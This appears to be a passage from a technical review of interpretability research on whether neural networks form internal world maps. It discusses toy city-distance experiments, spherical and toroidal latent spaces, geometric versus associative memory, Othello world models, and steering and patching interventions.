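The distance records contained enough information to locate each Atlantis city. On a plane, the distances to three known cities that are not in a line fix a position exactly, and each Atlantis city appeared in at least about a thousand records. Training failed to turn this information into a position on the shared map.

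Worse, distances interfered with what the network learned from other tasks. Park repeated the experiment with every pair of tasks and expected each pair to do at least as well as the better of its two tasks, but pairs that included distance did not. Park also fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the new records included distances than when they didn't.

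The location of Atlantis was not the problem, because a network that learned about Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty with distances, so a lack of capacity probably wasn't the problem either.

Park calls distance a "divergent" task because a network trained on it alone arranges its internal representations unusually. The similarity between two single-task networks partly predicted how well new cities would carry over from one task to the other. Park suggests that training on a divergent task stores new cities in directions that the shared map doesn't use. This is a hypothesis, since the evidence is a correlation and Park did not identify the mechanism. The experiment shows, however, that a network can have a good map of the places it already knows and still learn new places as facts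 unconnected to that map.

### Would a round world give a round map?

The first two principal components of the seven-task network's activations form a recognisable world map. It looks almost as good as the map from a linear probe, although principal components don't use the true coordinates. This is better evidence than a probe score because geography accounts for the largest differences between the cities' activations.

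A plot of two components is always flat, so its flatness isn't evidence that the network learned a flat world. A globe would still look different from a flat map in such a plot. From the side, its near and far continents would overlap, as in a photograph of a glass globe, and from above a pole it would appear as a disc. Park's plot resembles the rectangular chart used to generate the records, so the network did recover the flat world it was given, at least in outline. The learned surface may also bend in components that the plot leaves out.

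We don't know whether the flat map comes from the world or from the network. Testing this would require keeping the same cities and tasks but using great-circle distances and angles measured on a globe. If the network then formed a sphere, its map would depend on the shape of its world. If it formed the same flat map again, transformers might simply tend to form flat maps. Park published no results from the early trials on a sphere. Park argues that no inner geometry is canonical, and also that a change in the world's shape can be treated as a change in the task, such as a different formula for distance.

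Park is right that correct answers don't require any particular inner shape, but training still makes some shapes more likely than others. If it didn't, networks with no tasks in common would not have converged on similar shapes.

The grid walkers show one way a preference can arise. The first attention step gives each of the four moves its own direction in activation space and averages them. After two moves right and one up, the average is two thirds of a step right and one third of a step up, which gives the walker's position once the number of moves is known. This shortcut works because the order of moves doesn't affect where the walker ends up on a flat grid. On a globe, someone who starts on the equator and goes 10,000 km east and then 5,000 km north ends up at 90 degrees east, but going north first and then east along the parallel leads to the same latitude at about 127 degrees east.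 A network that averaged its moves would give the same position for both journeys, so it would need a different calculation for a round world.

#### When the inner shape does matter

The argument fails for networks whose training objective applies to their internal distances. In *Beyond Gaussian Worlds*, Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues (2026) trained image networks to give similar vectors to two images of nearly the same state. A network could meet that goal uselessly by giving every image the same vector, so the researchers also made the vectors as a whole spread out in a chosen shape: a flat cloud, a sphere or a torus (the surface of a doughnut).

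The images came from three invented worlds. In the flat world, they showed a robot at different positions on a plane. In the round world, they showed a model rabbit from every direction. In the third, they showed a robot arm with two joints, whose angles form a torus because each joint can turn full circle. The table gives the R² of a linear probe for the true state.

| World | Flat inner shape | Spherical inner shape | Toroidal inner shape |
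|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.995 | 0.909 | 0.606 |
| Sphere | 0.669 | 0.998 | 0.921 |
| Torus | 0.493 | 0.737 | 0.996 |

Each world was most recoverable when the inner shape matched it, although the torus result averages only the five of ten runs that succeeded. A flat inner shape has room for only two of the sphere's three coordinates, and each coordinate accounts for a third of the variation, so the expected R² is about 0.67, which explains the 0.669. The network had in effect flattened the sphere so that its near and far sides overlapped, as in a photograph of a glass globe. Some overlap is unavoidable, because any continuous map from a sphere to a plane puts at least one pair of opposite points in the same place (the Borsuk–Ulam theorem). Park's networks don't have this problem because their cities are separate codes and a network can cut its map anywhere between them.

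Part of the mismatch therefore comes from the number of dimensions, but shape matters too. The researchers also tested products of two high-dimensional spheres. In the largest of these worlds, R² was 0.97 with the matching shape and 0.79 with a flat one that had the same number of coordinates.

Nicollier and colleagues also prove that if the true states are spread evenly over a sphere and the inner shape is a sphere, the best possible network recovers every position exactly, apart from a rotation or mirror image. The reason is similar to the one behind maps from word counts. The coordinates x, y and z are the functions that vary most slowly over a sphere, so they change least between two similar images.

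The researchers in these experiments imposed one canonical inner geometry, so they didn't test whether a network would find the sphere by itself. Language models are closer to Park's case, since they are trained only on their predictions. Even so, Berdnikov and Liokumovich found a sphere and no flat chart in the leading components of models whose training text covered the night sky, which suggests that a network can tend towards the shape of its world even when it is free to use any shape.

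### Networks trained on curved surfaces

In *Manifold Navigation Learning Using Recurrent Networks*, Dayton, Rengaswami and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks can keep track of movement on surfaces of different shapes. They used a flat square, the southern half of a sphere, a torus and a model of San Augustin Peak in New Mexico based on laser measurements. For each surface, they generated 100,000 random walks and 100,000 smoother paths, more like a vehicle's. A recurrent network with a memory of 32 numbers received the starting position and the velocity at each of 100 steps, and predicted the position after each step.

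The positions, velocities and predictions were all flat-chart coordinates. The surface entered only through the training error, which the researchers calculated by placing the predicted and true positions on the surface and measuring the straight-line distance between them. For comparison, they added up the velocities, which is exact on a plane and approximately right for short steps on other surfaces. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 100,000, for networks trained on the errors at 14 selected steps.

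| Surface | Random walk: adding velocities | Random walk: network | Smooth path: adding velocities | Smooth path: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 0 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| Hemisphere | 5 | 6 | 200 | 13 |
| Torus | 387 | 29 | 742 | 46 |
| Mountain | 1,268 | 271 | 225 | 31 |

The network was far more accurate than addition on the torus and the mountain, and on smooth paths over the hemisphere, so it must have learned some correction for the way these surfaces bend. On random walks over the hemisphere, however, addition was slightly more accurate. The network's error also didn't simply rise with curvature. For random walks, its error was higher on the plane than on the hemisphere, and almost as high as on the torus. A plane has no curvature to learn, so much of the remaining error there, and perhaps elsewhere, comes from the network adding imperfectly.

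Dayton and colleagues did not examine the network's memory, so we can't tell from the experiment whether its internal arrangement differed between surfaces. Decoding positions would not mean much, because the network's task is to output coordinates. The experiment tested how surfaces bend, but probably not how they join up. They cut the sphere in half, and the path-generating program redrew any step that would have left the chart, so probably no path crossed a seam.

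Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track movement in flat arenas. Some units were active at regularly repeating positions, like the grid cells in mammals' brains, and some responded to the arena's borders. If every unit's activity repeats at the same spacing in two directions, the network's state returns to where it started after one period in either direction, so the states form a torus even though the arena is flat. *The Principle of Isomorphism* (2025) describes a model that represents position this way, though its designers built in the torus. The model is a clear example of Park's point that a working inner map need not have the world's shape.

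In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) compared flat and round toy Earths. They trained networks to predict whether a buried treasure was close to a fixed point. The distances to the two poles normally change in opposite directions, but on the round Earth, digging deeper brings you to a smaller sphere, which shortens both. On the flat Earth, depth doesn't affect either distance. The researchers looked for signs of this conflict in the trained networks. Over 50 simulations, a measure that gave more weight to directions that affected the network's answer was higher for the round Earth (p = 0.005), but the difference was not significant with an unweighted measure (p = 0.12).

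This is evidence that a world's shape can be reflected inside a network, but not that the network inferred the shape, because the relationships between depth and the distances to the two poles were already in the data. Each input was a noisy mixture of all three. The researchers also tried five ranges of examples for the weighted measure and used the one that gave the clearest difference, although the difference was in the same direction for all five.

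#### Counting holes

Persistent homology is the most direct way to test how the space of a network's activations is connected. The method places a ball around each activation and expands the balls until they overlap. Loops and enclosed cavities appear in the merged shape and later fill in, and those that last over a wide range of ball sizes are probably real features of the data. A flat sheet has no lasting loop or cavity, a sphere has one cavity and no loop, and a torus has two independent loops and one cavity. These counts don't change when the surface bends or stretches, so researchers could use them to identify a closed globe even if it were too distorted to recognize by comparing distances.

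The method has found the expected structure in worlds simpler than a globe. *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports lasting loops in networks trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. The loops appeared during grokking, when a network that has memorised its training examples begins to solve new ones.

*CHyLL* (2025) comes closer to the problem of a map with a seam. It is a method for learning motion that includes sudden jumps. Its test worlds include a torus and a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside or outside. The coordinates in the data jump, but the paths in the learned inner space are smooth, and for the Klein bottle the loops and cavities matched those of the true surface. Accuracy fell when the researchers reduced the inner space from four dimensions to three, where a Klein bottle can't fit without passing through itself.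 A sphere needs only three dimensions, so the number of dimensions should not be an obstacle for a network that learns about a round Earth.

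## Does learning local facts force a global map to form?

Suppose a network is trained only on pairs of neighbouring places, with no distances or directions. Will its embeddings still reflect how far apart non-neighbouring places are?

The facts about which places are neighbours are enough to work out the shape of the world. A line of sixty places and a ring of sixty places differ by only one such fact, that the last place adjoins the first. But a network can store all these facts without working out the shape. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the places along a line have the vectors (1,1,0,0,…), (0,1,1,0,…), (0,0,1,1,…) and so on. The dot product is 1 for neighbours and 0 for every other pair, so the vectors contain all the neighbour facts. Yet two places that are two steps apart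 on the line are as far apart in this space as the two ends of the line.

Learning local facts therefore doesn't logically require a global map to form. Training might still produce one, but the results of two recent studies seem to conflict on whether it does.

### Two ways to store neighbours

Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish associative memory from geometric memory. In associative memory, each place u has an arbitrary embedding Φ(u), roughly at right angles to all the others, and a weight matrix W holds the facts. The network's score for v as a neighbour of u is

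score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = Σ Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ over all neighbouring pairs (a, b).

Because the embeddings are at right angles, every term in the sum is zero unless it belongs to the pair being scored. The score is high for neighbouring pairs and close to zero for all other pairs. This is a lookup table, and the embeddings contain no information about where anything is.

Geometric memory scores two places u and v by the dot product of their embeddings, Φ(u) · Φ(v), without a table. Neighbours have similar embeddings, and the similarity falls as the number of steps between two places grows. The network can therefore estimate how close two places are even if they never appeared together in training.

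Embeddings can also have a structure that isn't a map. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on random facts, which have no layout to discover. Each subject's embedding became a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a later layer picked out the requested attribute. That layer worked without retraining on a new set of random facts when the researchers gave the subjects suitable embeddings. A network that stored cities this way might add a vector for "in France" to one for "on the Rhône". The embeddings of French cities would then be close together even if the network hadn't learned which city was further north.

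### Finding a route from memory

The main experiment by Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a layout like a railway hub with thousands of separate branch lines, each with the same number of stations. Every station had an arbitrary name. The neural networks learned all pairs of adjacent stations, in both directions. For 75 percent of the lines, they also learned to give the whole route from the hub when told the last station. The test was to give the route for the remaining lines, which the networks had seen only as separate pairs.

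The first step is the hardest because the network has to choose the right line out of thousands. After that, it only has to name the next station. With a lookup table, the network would have to trace the line back from the last station, one station at a time, before it could answer. Training doesn't reward a partly correct trace, so learning to do this should get exponentially harder as the line gets longer.

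Transformers nevertheless learned the task on networks of up to 50,000 stations, in some cases with 100 percent accuracy on the unseen lines. They succeeded even when trained only on the first step. Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention, also succeeded. The models seem to have managed this because stations on the same line had similar embeddings, so a model could pick as the first station the one whose embedding was most similar to the last station's. When the researchers froze a transformer's embeddings at random values, it still hadn't learned the task after 50,000 passes through the data.

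This is good evidence that the embeddings contain more than the neighbour facts, but a label for each line would be enough to pass the test. Llama-2 raised the same problem, since a signal for each country could be mistaken for a map. Better evidence of graded distances comes from small worlds, including a ring of 15 places. On the ring, a transformer's embeddings of two places were gradually less similar the farther apart the places were.

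### Why the researchers find this surprising

Noroozizadeh and colleagues considered several ordinary reasons for a network to build a map, and found that none was sufficient.

The stations on each line clustered even when the researchers trained networks only on adjacent pairs, so the clustering did not require the route-finding task, which is easier with a map. Further training on the first step then gave high accuracy on unseen lines, but the accuracy soon collapsed again.

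Small networks with frozen embeddings memorised every pair, so a lack of room for a lookup table doesn't explain why a map forms either. Memorising was also faster. A wide network could learn the table in two training steps, whereas a map took about a hundred or more.

A map doesn't save space here either. Listing the next place for each of 15 places in a ring takes about 59 bits, while giving each place two coordinates, precise enough to keep the places apart, takes about 87. Coordinates did save space for Park's cities, because every pair of cities had its own distance and the coordinates replaced millions of numbers.

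Their partial explanation is spectral bias, a tendency of training to favour certain eigenvectors. Take a table A with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and a 0 for every other pair. Its eigenvectors on a ring are waves, much like those of the co-occurrence table for the months. A wave that completes n cycles around a ring of N places has the eigenvalue

λₙ = 2 cos(360° × n/N).

Raising A to the power ℓ gives the number of ℓ-step routes between each pair of places and raises each eigenvalue to the same power. Among the waves with positive eigenvalues, the slow ones therefore fade least as routes get longer. An embedding that keeps only the slow waves gains information about distant places that no single fact contains.

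To study this bias alone, the researchers removed the middle layers, which left a network that had to use Φ(u) · Φ(v) as its score. They gave it 100 numbers per place, far more than it needed, and no penalty on large weights. On the ring of 15, it still used only two directions, which together place the points on a circle. Existing theories explain such results by a shortage of dimensions or a penalty on the weights, and neither applied here. Compression was essential to the circle of months that Karkada and colleagues recovered, so this experiment suggests that maps can form under broader conditions. The researchers describe how the unwanted waves die out during training but have not fully proved why. They also can't yet explain why a deeper network, which could use a lookup table, would prefer a map.

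Deeper networks gave rougher maps, and some of them zigzagged, with neighbours far apart and places two steps apart close together. This happens because the dot product of an embedding with itself is large, so a purely geometric memory would predict that each place is its own neighbour. A wave that alternates between positive and negative from one place to the next corrects this error. On the ring of 15, the fastest wave has an eigenvalue of −1.96, which is larger in magnitude than the slowest wave's 1.83. Training the network to count every place as its own neighbour adds 1 to both, giving −0.96 and 2.83. When the researchers did this, the zigzag largely disappeared.

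### Sixty places and no map

In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained eight-layer transformers to name a neighbour of each of 60 places. The transformers were over 99.9 percent accurate in every world. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the number of steps separating two places and the distance between their activations in the final layer. This correlation is 1 if both measures put the pairs of places in the same order and about 0 if the measures are unrelated.

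The experiments used chains, cycles, 3-regular worlds (in which every place has three links, with no overall layout) and small worlds. A small world starts as a ring in which each place is linked to the two nearest on either side. A fifth of the links are then moved to random places. In the main runs, links were one-way except in the small worlds.

| World | Main runs | All links two-way | Trained on eight-step walks |
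|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Cycle | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 3-regular | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Small world | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

A chain has two ends, while a cycle closes on itself, a difference similar to that between a flat Earth and a round one. The networks memorised the one fact that distinguishes the two, but the distances between their activations were almost unrelated to the layout of either.

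Even a perfect circle would score below 1 on the one-way cycle, because going from one place to the next takes one step and coming back takes 59, while the distance between two activations is the same in both directions. The circle would score about 0.75 if each pair counts once, and exactly zero if each pair counts in both directions. By contrast, a straight line would score 1 on the chain, and a perfect circle would score 1 on the two-way cycle, where the networks scored 0.15.

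Reddy and colleagues attribute the differences to symmetry. In a cycle all places are interchangeable, so many arrangements would suit the task as well as the correct one. But their results fit this explanation poorly. The places in an unaltered ring with two neighbours on each side are also interchangeable, yet the correlation there was 0.56. It was only 0.04 in a one-way chain, where no two places are interchangeable. The researchers reply that the chain's places are interchangeable for the task's purposes, since each has one successor.

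Shared neighbours may be a simpler explanation. Training tends to give two places similar activations if they have similar answers. In a one-way ring, no two places have the same successor, so this tendency doesn't make any pair similar. In a two-way ring with one neighbour on each side, places two steps apart share a neighbour but adjacent places don't, which favours a zigzag. With two neighbours on each side, adjacent places share two of their four neighbours.

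The strengths of the waves show the same thing. Links to the second-nearest places add 2 cos(720° × n/N) to each eigenvalue. The table lists the sizes of the eigenvalues for rings of 60 places. For the one-way ring, it lists the singular values, which play the same role.

| Ring of 60 places | Slowest wave | Strongest wave that separates neighbours | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, one successor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
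| Two-way, one neighbour on each side | 1.99 | 2.00 | 0.15 |
| Two-way, two neighbours on each side | 3.95 | 2.24 | 0.56 |

The slow wave that would lay the places out in a circle has a clear advantage only in the last row, which is also the only case where the networks formed a recognisable map. Three cases are too few to prove the explanation, but if it is right, geography favours the formation of a map because neighbouring countries often share other neighbours. France and Germany, for example, border each other, and both border Belgium, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

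### How far do the two studies conflict?

The studies agree that memorising neighbours doesn't guarantee a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues themselves produced a pure lookup table on their ring of 15 by starting with embeddings about 50 times larger than usual and training at a low learning rate. Raising the learning rate or penalising large weights restored the map.

The two studies disagree about what happens by default in simple rings. Noroozizadeh and colleagues report maps in small worlds even from one-way links, while Reddy and colleagues found none in one-way rings of 60 places. The number of places doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation was also about zero in rings of 16. The training task doesn't explain it either, since both studies include networks that only had to name neighbours. The choice of layer also makes little difference, as the correlation for the one-way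 ring was 0.06 at the input embeddings.

The measures of geometry differ more. Reddy and colleagues tested whether internal distances match the world's distances. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also count a memory as geometric if a probe could recover the layout from some of its directions, even if the raw distances are jumbled. A zigzagging ring could therefore count as a map under their measure but fail Reddy and colleagues' test. But some of the evidence that maps form from one-way links is visual, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that their plotting method can introduce global structure.

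A probe could help settle this only if the researchers tested it on places left out of the fit, because the networks in Reddy and colleagues' main runs have 128 numbers for each of just 60 places.

The networks themselves may also differ. Noroozizadeh and colleagues used the same vector for a place as input and as output, which directly pulls each place's vector towards those of its neighbours. When they used separate vectors, their transformer's embeddings zigzagged. Reddy and colleagues don't specify whether they shared vectors this way or what initial size the embeddings had, and either could affect the result.

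The role of compression is also unclear. In the 3-regular worlds, the correlation fell from 0.62 with 32 numbers per place to 0.28 with 256, as one would expect if limited space encourages maps to form. But the correlation stayed near 0.63 in small worlds and near zero in chains and cycles, regardless of how many numbers were used.

### When the next step depends on position

In both of these studies, every token names a place, so a network can look up the answer. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* uses moves as tokens instead, so a network has to work out where the walker is.

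One walker must return to its starting point after exactly 20 moves. If it is x squares to the right of the start and y squares above it, with τ moves left, the probability that it moves right is

P(right) = ¼ (1 − (x + y)/τ)(1 − (x − y)/τ).

After seven moves, a walker three squares to the right of the start has 13 moves remaining. It should move right 15 percent of the time and left 38 percent of the time. All routes that reach the same square in the same number of moves require the same prediction, so a network benefits from treating them alike.

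The transformers represented more than they needed to predict the next move. In a version with obstacles, the walker could move only up or down from each of three squares, so the best prediction was the same for all three. The activations after the first attention step still differed between these squares. Three numbers, two for average displacement and one for elapsed time, accounted for 86 to 99 percent of the variation in these activations, which is much stronger evidence of a map than a successful probe.

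The study's 60 recurrent networks predicted the moves equally well, but the same numbers accounted for only part of the variation. Optimal prediction therefore determines what information a network needs, but the network's design affects whether it represents that information as a clean map.

### Coordinates as arbitrary tokens

Even a network that receives coordinates may have to learn which ones are close together. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate, which ran from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own token. The tokens didn't indicate that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, so the network had to infer the order of the intervals from how positions tended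 to follow one another in the data.

The orbit network's predictions of where the planets would go next had an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues tested what else it had learned with an inductive bias probe, which meant training it further on small sets of examples from a new task and looking at how it extrapolated. A network that organises its knowledge by the true state of the world should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same state, but the orbit network often didn't. When the researchers trained it to predict the force on each planet, formulas fitted to its predictions differed between five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law of gravitation.

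The same researchers tested a simpler spatial world, a line of two to five positions along which a walker moves left, moves right or stays put. Each new task randomly labeled every position 0 or 1. On the five-position line, the networks' top predictions were all legal moves, but the networks did not reliably give the same label to different walks that ended at the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78. Scores fell as the line got longer.

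The networks tended to group positions from which the same moves are legal, such as all the positions on a line except the two ends. The transformers in the grid-walk study distinguished between squares even when the next move was the same. Both results can be true because the studies tested different things. Activations can contain the exact position even if further training on a handful of examples picks up a coarser grouping.

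Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to its tokens. They fitted a weighted sum to the embeddings that Vafa and colleagues had released, to see whether the 7,000 intervals were in the right order. R² was about 0.86 for both coordinates. That sounds high, but over such a wide range it leaves a typical error of about 11 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is further than Saturn. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. The network predicted positions almost perfectly even though its embeddings held only a crude map of them. (Later layers might hold a better one, which this test would miss.)

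To find out what a good map requires, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on points that swing back and forth along a line. With V intervals and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of intervals makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. Each token needs enough examples to reveal its neighbours. Using more than about eight numbers per embedding hardly helped, and the improvement from extra data slowed at larger scales. Cutting the number of intervals from 7,000 to 128 helped far more.

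The other remedy was to replace the tokens with ordinary numerical coordinates, so that nearby positions have similar representations from the start. Small errors then accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training prevented this, and the resulting networks performed better than the token-based ones at every amount of data tested.

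Even with smooth space, what the network learned depended on how many earlier positions it received. With 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly and the gravitational force less well. With only two, they recovered the force better than the dimensions. Recovering the force here is a more limited success than recovering Newton's law in the original setting, because the Sun was always at the centre with the same mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and did not repeat the test of extrapolation.

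A model that is given smooth coordinates doesn't have to discover the map. Place names don't supply such coordinates, but some text does, such as the numerical code that helped Chu and colleagues' models in unfamiliar parts of Los Angeles and London.

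## How do interventions test whether a network uses its map?

Researchers test whether a network uses its map by changing the map while the network is running and checking whether the answers change to match. A probe can't show this, because the later layers may never use the map it finds.

Heinzerling and Inui (2024) mention a more general limit of probing in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. If different prompts always produce different activations, anything a person could extract from the prompt could in principle also be extracted from the activation, so a probe measures only how easy the extraction is.

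### Steering, ablation and patching

A typical intervention on a map has five steps:

1. Find a direction d, of length 1, along which the activations for places run from south to north.
2. Predict the effect. If the network uses d as latitude, moving Rome's activation along d should produce answers that fit a place further north.
3. Run the network on a sentence about Rome, replace the activation h at one layer with an edited version, and let the remaining layers finish.
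4. Measure how the output changes, for edits of several sizes and in both directions.
5. Repeat the experiment with random edits of equal size.

The last step is there because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a network. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the formulas for such a test. The edited activation is

h′ = h + αΔd,

where Δ is the average gap along d between two groups. If the groups were Italian and Norwegian cities, α = 1 would move Rome about as far north as a typical Norwegian city. The random edits have exactly the same length but point in random directions, which in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles to d. With 4,096 numbers, the typical cosine between the two is about 1/64. A direction for some other property, such as population, makes a stricter control, because real activations hardly vary along most random directions and the later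 layers may barely respond to them.

Adding a multiple of a direction is known as steering. Ablation removes the information instead:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d,

where μ is the average activation. Every place now has the same value along d. If the network needs d, its answers about north and south should get worse.

Patching copies all or part of an activation from one input into another. For example, researchers can replace Paris's activation in one sentence with Tokyo's from another. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, describes an edit that changes only the country, so that the model should place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. Of these methods, steering can reveal the most about geometry, because it can put a city at positions between or beyond those of real cities.

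### A board that nobody showed the network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of test for world models, using the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips them. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random games, given only as lists of moves, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. When they removed every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the rate was still only 0.02 percent, so the network had not simply memorised games.

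A small nonlinear probe could read the contents of each square with an error of 1.7 percent at the best layer. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activation in small steps until the probe's output for a chosen disc changed to the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal predictions and missed legal moves. The average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had never encountered such boards, so it was probably working out the legal moves from the disc positions.

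Linear probes had failed, with errors above 20 percent. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that those probes had targeted the wrong property. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, rather than whether it is black or white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum of the network's activations can't give its colour on every turn. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was up to 99.6 percent accurate. Adding the probe's direction at each layer was enough to flip a disc in the network's map, with 0.10 errors compared with 2.72 without the edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence of a learned board in seven families of models, including Llama-2 and Mistral.

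### Moving a city

In December 2023, Chen and colleagues applied the same approach to cities. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, both with fewer than two billion parameters, and trained a classifier to name a city's country from the model's last layer. They then edited the city's activation at an earlier layer. The classifier became more accurate when they moved the activation towards the city's true coordinates, as judged by the probe, and less accurate when they moved it away. Adding random noise to the activation did not affect the classifier's accuracy.

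The effect was small. On average, the score for the correct country rose by 0.122, which improves its odds against any other country by about 13 percent if the other scores stay the same. When the researchers moved Tokyo to Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but the classifier still predicted Japan. The classifier is also an indirect test, because the researchers trained it to identify countries and it could respond to location information that the model never uses.

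A more direct test, run only on GPT-Neo, checked the model's own next word after "is located in the country of". Editing the activation for 80 steps towards the true location raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points, while 80 steps away from it lowered accuracy by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could hardly help. But there is no natural limit to moving away from a location, so 80 steps may have pushed the activation far outside its normal range, where almost any edit would ruin the answer. They report no random edits for comparison in this test.

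Edits that follow a probe's own gradient also tend to be weak because the gradient gives the smallest edit that produces the desired probe output, and this may not resemble the difference between two real places. Suppose the first number in an activation is latitude plus population, in suitable units, and the second is population alone. The probe subtracts the second from the first to get the latitude. To add 10 degrees, the gradient edit adds 5 to the first number and subtracts 5 from the second, which also lowers the encoded population. In a real city 10 degrees further north with the same population, the first number would be 10 higher and the second would be unchanged. A better direction for the edit would be the average activation of northern places minus that of southern places with similar populations.

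Heinzerling and Inui tried larger edits on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, using directions that predicted the model's own answers. When they moved the model's activation for the philosopher Karl Popper along a direction for birth year, its answer changed from 1902 to 1929 and then to later years. They measured how consistently the answers rose with the size of the edit, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Over 100 test cases for each property, the average was 0.84 for birth year but only 0.55 for longitude.

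### Above, below and behind

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, studied relations between objects. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and fitted linear probes to the activation at the last word. The probes identified the relation almost perfectly.

The researchers then tested whether relations combine like arrows on a map. They added the average activation for "above" to the one for "right" and compared the direction of the sum with that of the average activation for "diagonally above and to the right". After they reduced the activations to a few principal components, the angle between the two averaged 6 degrees across the four diagonals, so the relations do combine in the reduced space. In the full activation space the average angle was 67 degrees. The cosine of 67 degrees is about 0.4,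 so the sum accounts for only about 16 percent of the squared length of the diagonal relation's vector and misses most of what the model represents about that relation.

The intervention added a direction to the activation at the last token of the prompt, and the model was asked where the object was.

| Direction added | Answers that matched it, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
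| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

The overall rate was 74.3 percent. Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this space to generate its answers. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several tokens long, but length doesn't explain the result for "behind", which is a single word.

The high scores may have a simpler explanation. The researchers added a direction just before the model answered, and the correct answer was the name of that direction. A vector that only made the word "above" more likely would have scored 100 percent without moving anything on an internal map. The table of results also has no row for random edits. Asking a question with a different answer would be a better test. For example, if the cup is now above the table, the model should say that the table is below the cup.

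### Ruling out other explanations

Steering can produce activations that no real input would. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for the weekdays form a ring. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. When they followed a curve fitted through the average activations for the seven days, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they moved in a straight line across the ring, the answer tended to jump directly to the final day. Across four tasks, outputs along the curve were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those along the straight line. A straight edit on a globe has the same problem because it passes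 through the interior, where there are no places.

Researchers can avoid unnatural activations by keeping edits close to real ones, either by following a fitted curve or by patching in values from another input. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses patching for this reason. But unnatural activations can't explain every successful edit. The edited Othello network listed the correct moves for a board that legal play can't reach, which it would not have done if the edit had merely broken it.

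Backup pathways cause the opposite error, in which an edit fails even though the network uses the map. When Li and colleagues flipped an Othello disc at one layer, the next layer restored its original color because it could still use unedited information about earlier moves. The flip lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. Heinzerling and Inui edited five consecutive layers and up to four tokens for the same reason. A probe on the later layers can show whether an edit has survived.

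A network can have more than one method. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the Othello network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than a probe could recover the whole board, which suggests a shortcut. The network was still using the board, because edits in these late positions gave an average of only 0.112 errors. So if an edit has no effect, the network may have used another method.

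An edit may also work through a correlated feature. Editing along a latitude direction could change how the network represents a city's climate, language or country, any of which could change the answer. Huang and colleagues therefore measure how often the targeted attribute takes its new value and how often the other attributes keep their old ones. For cities, the attributes include country, continent, language, latitude and longitude. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark, finds that country, continent and language can generally be separated.

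Directions for numeric properties are less specific. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, Heinzerling and Inui's edits scored 0.65 on average for the property they targeted and 0.53 for other properties, which suggests that some directions represent only "a larger number". Some side effects are legitimate, however. Someone born later should usually die later, and an edit that moves a city north should change its neighbours but not its population.

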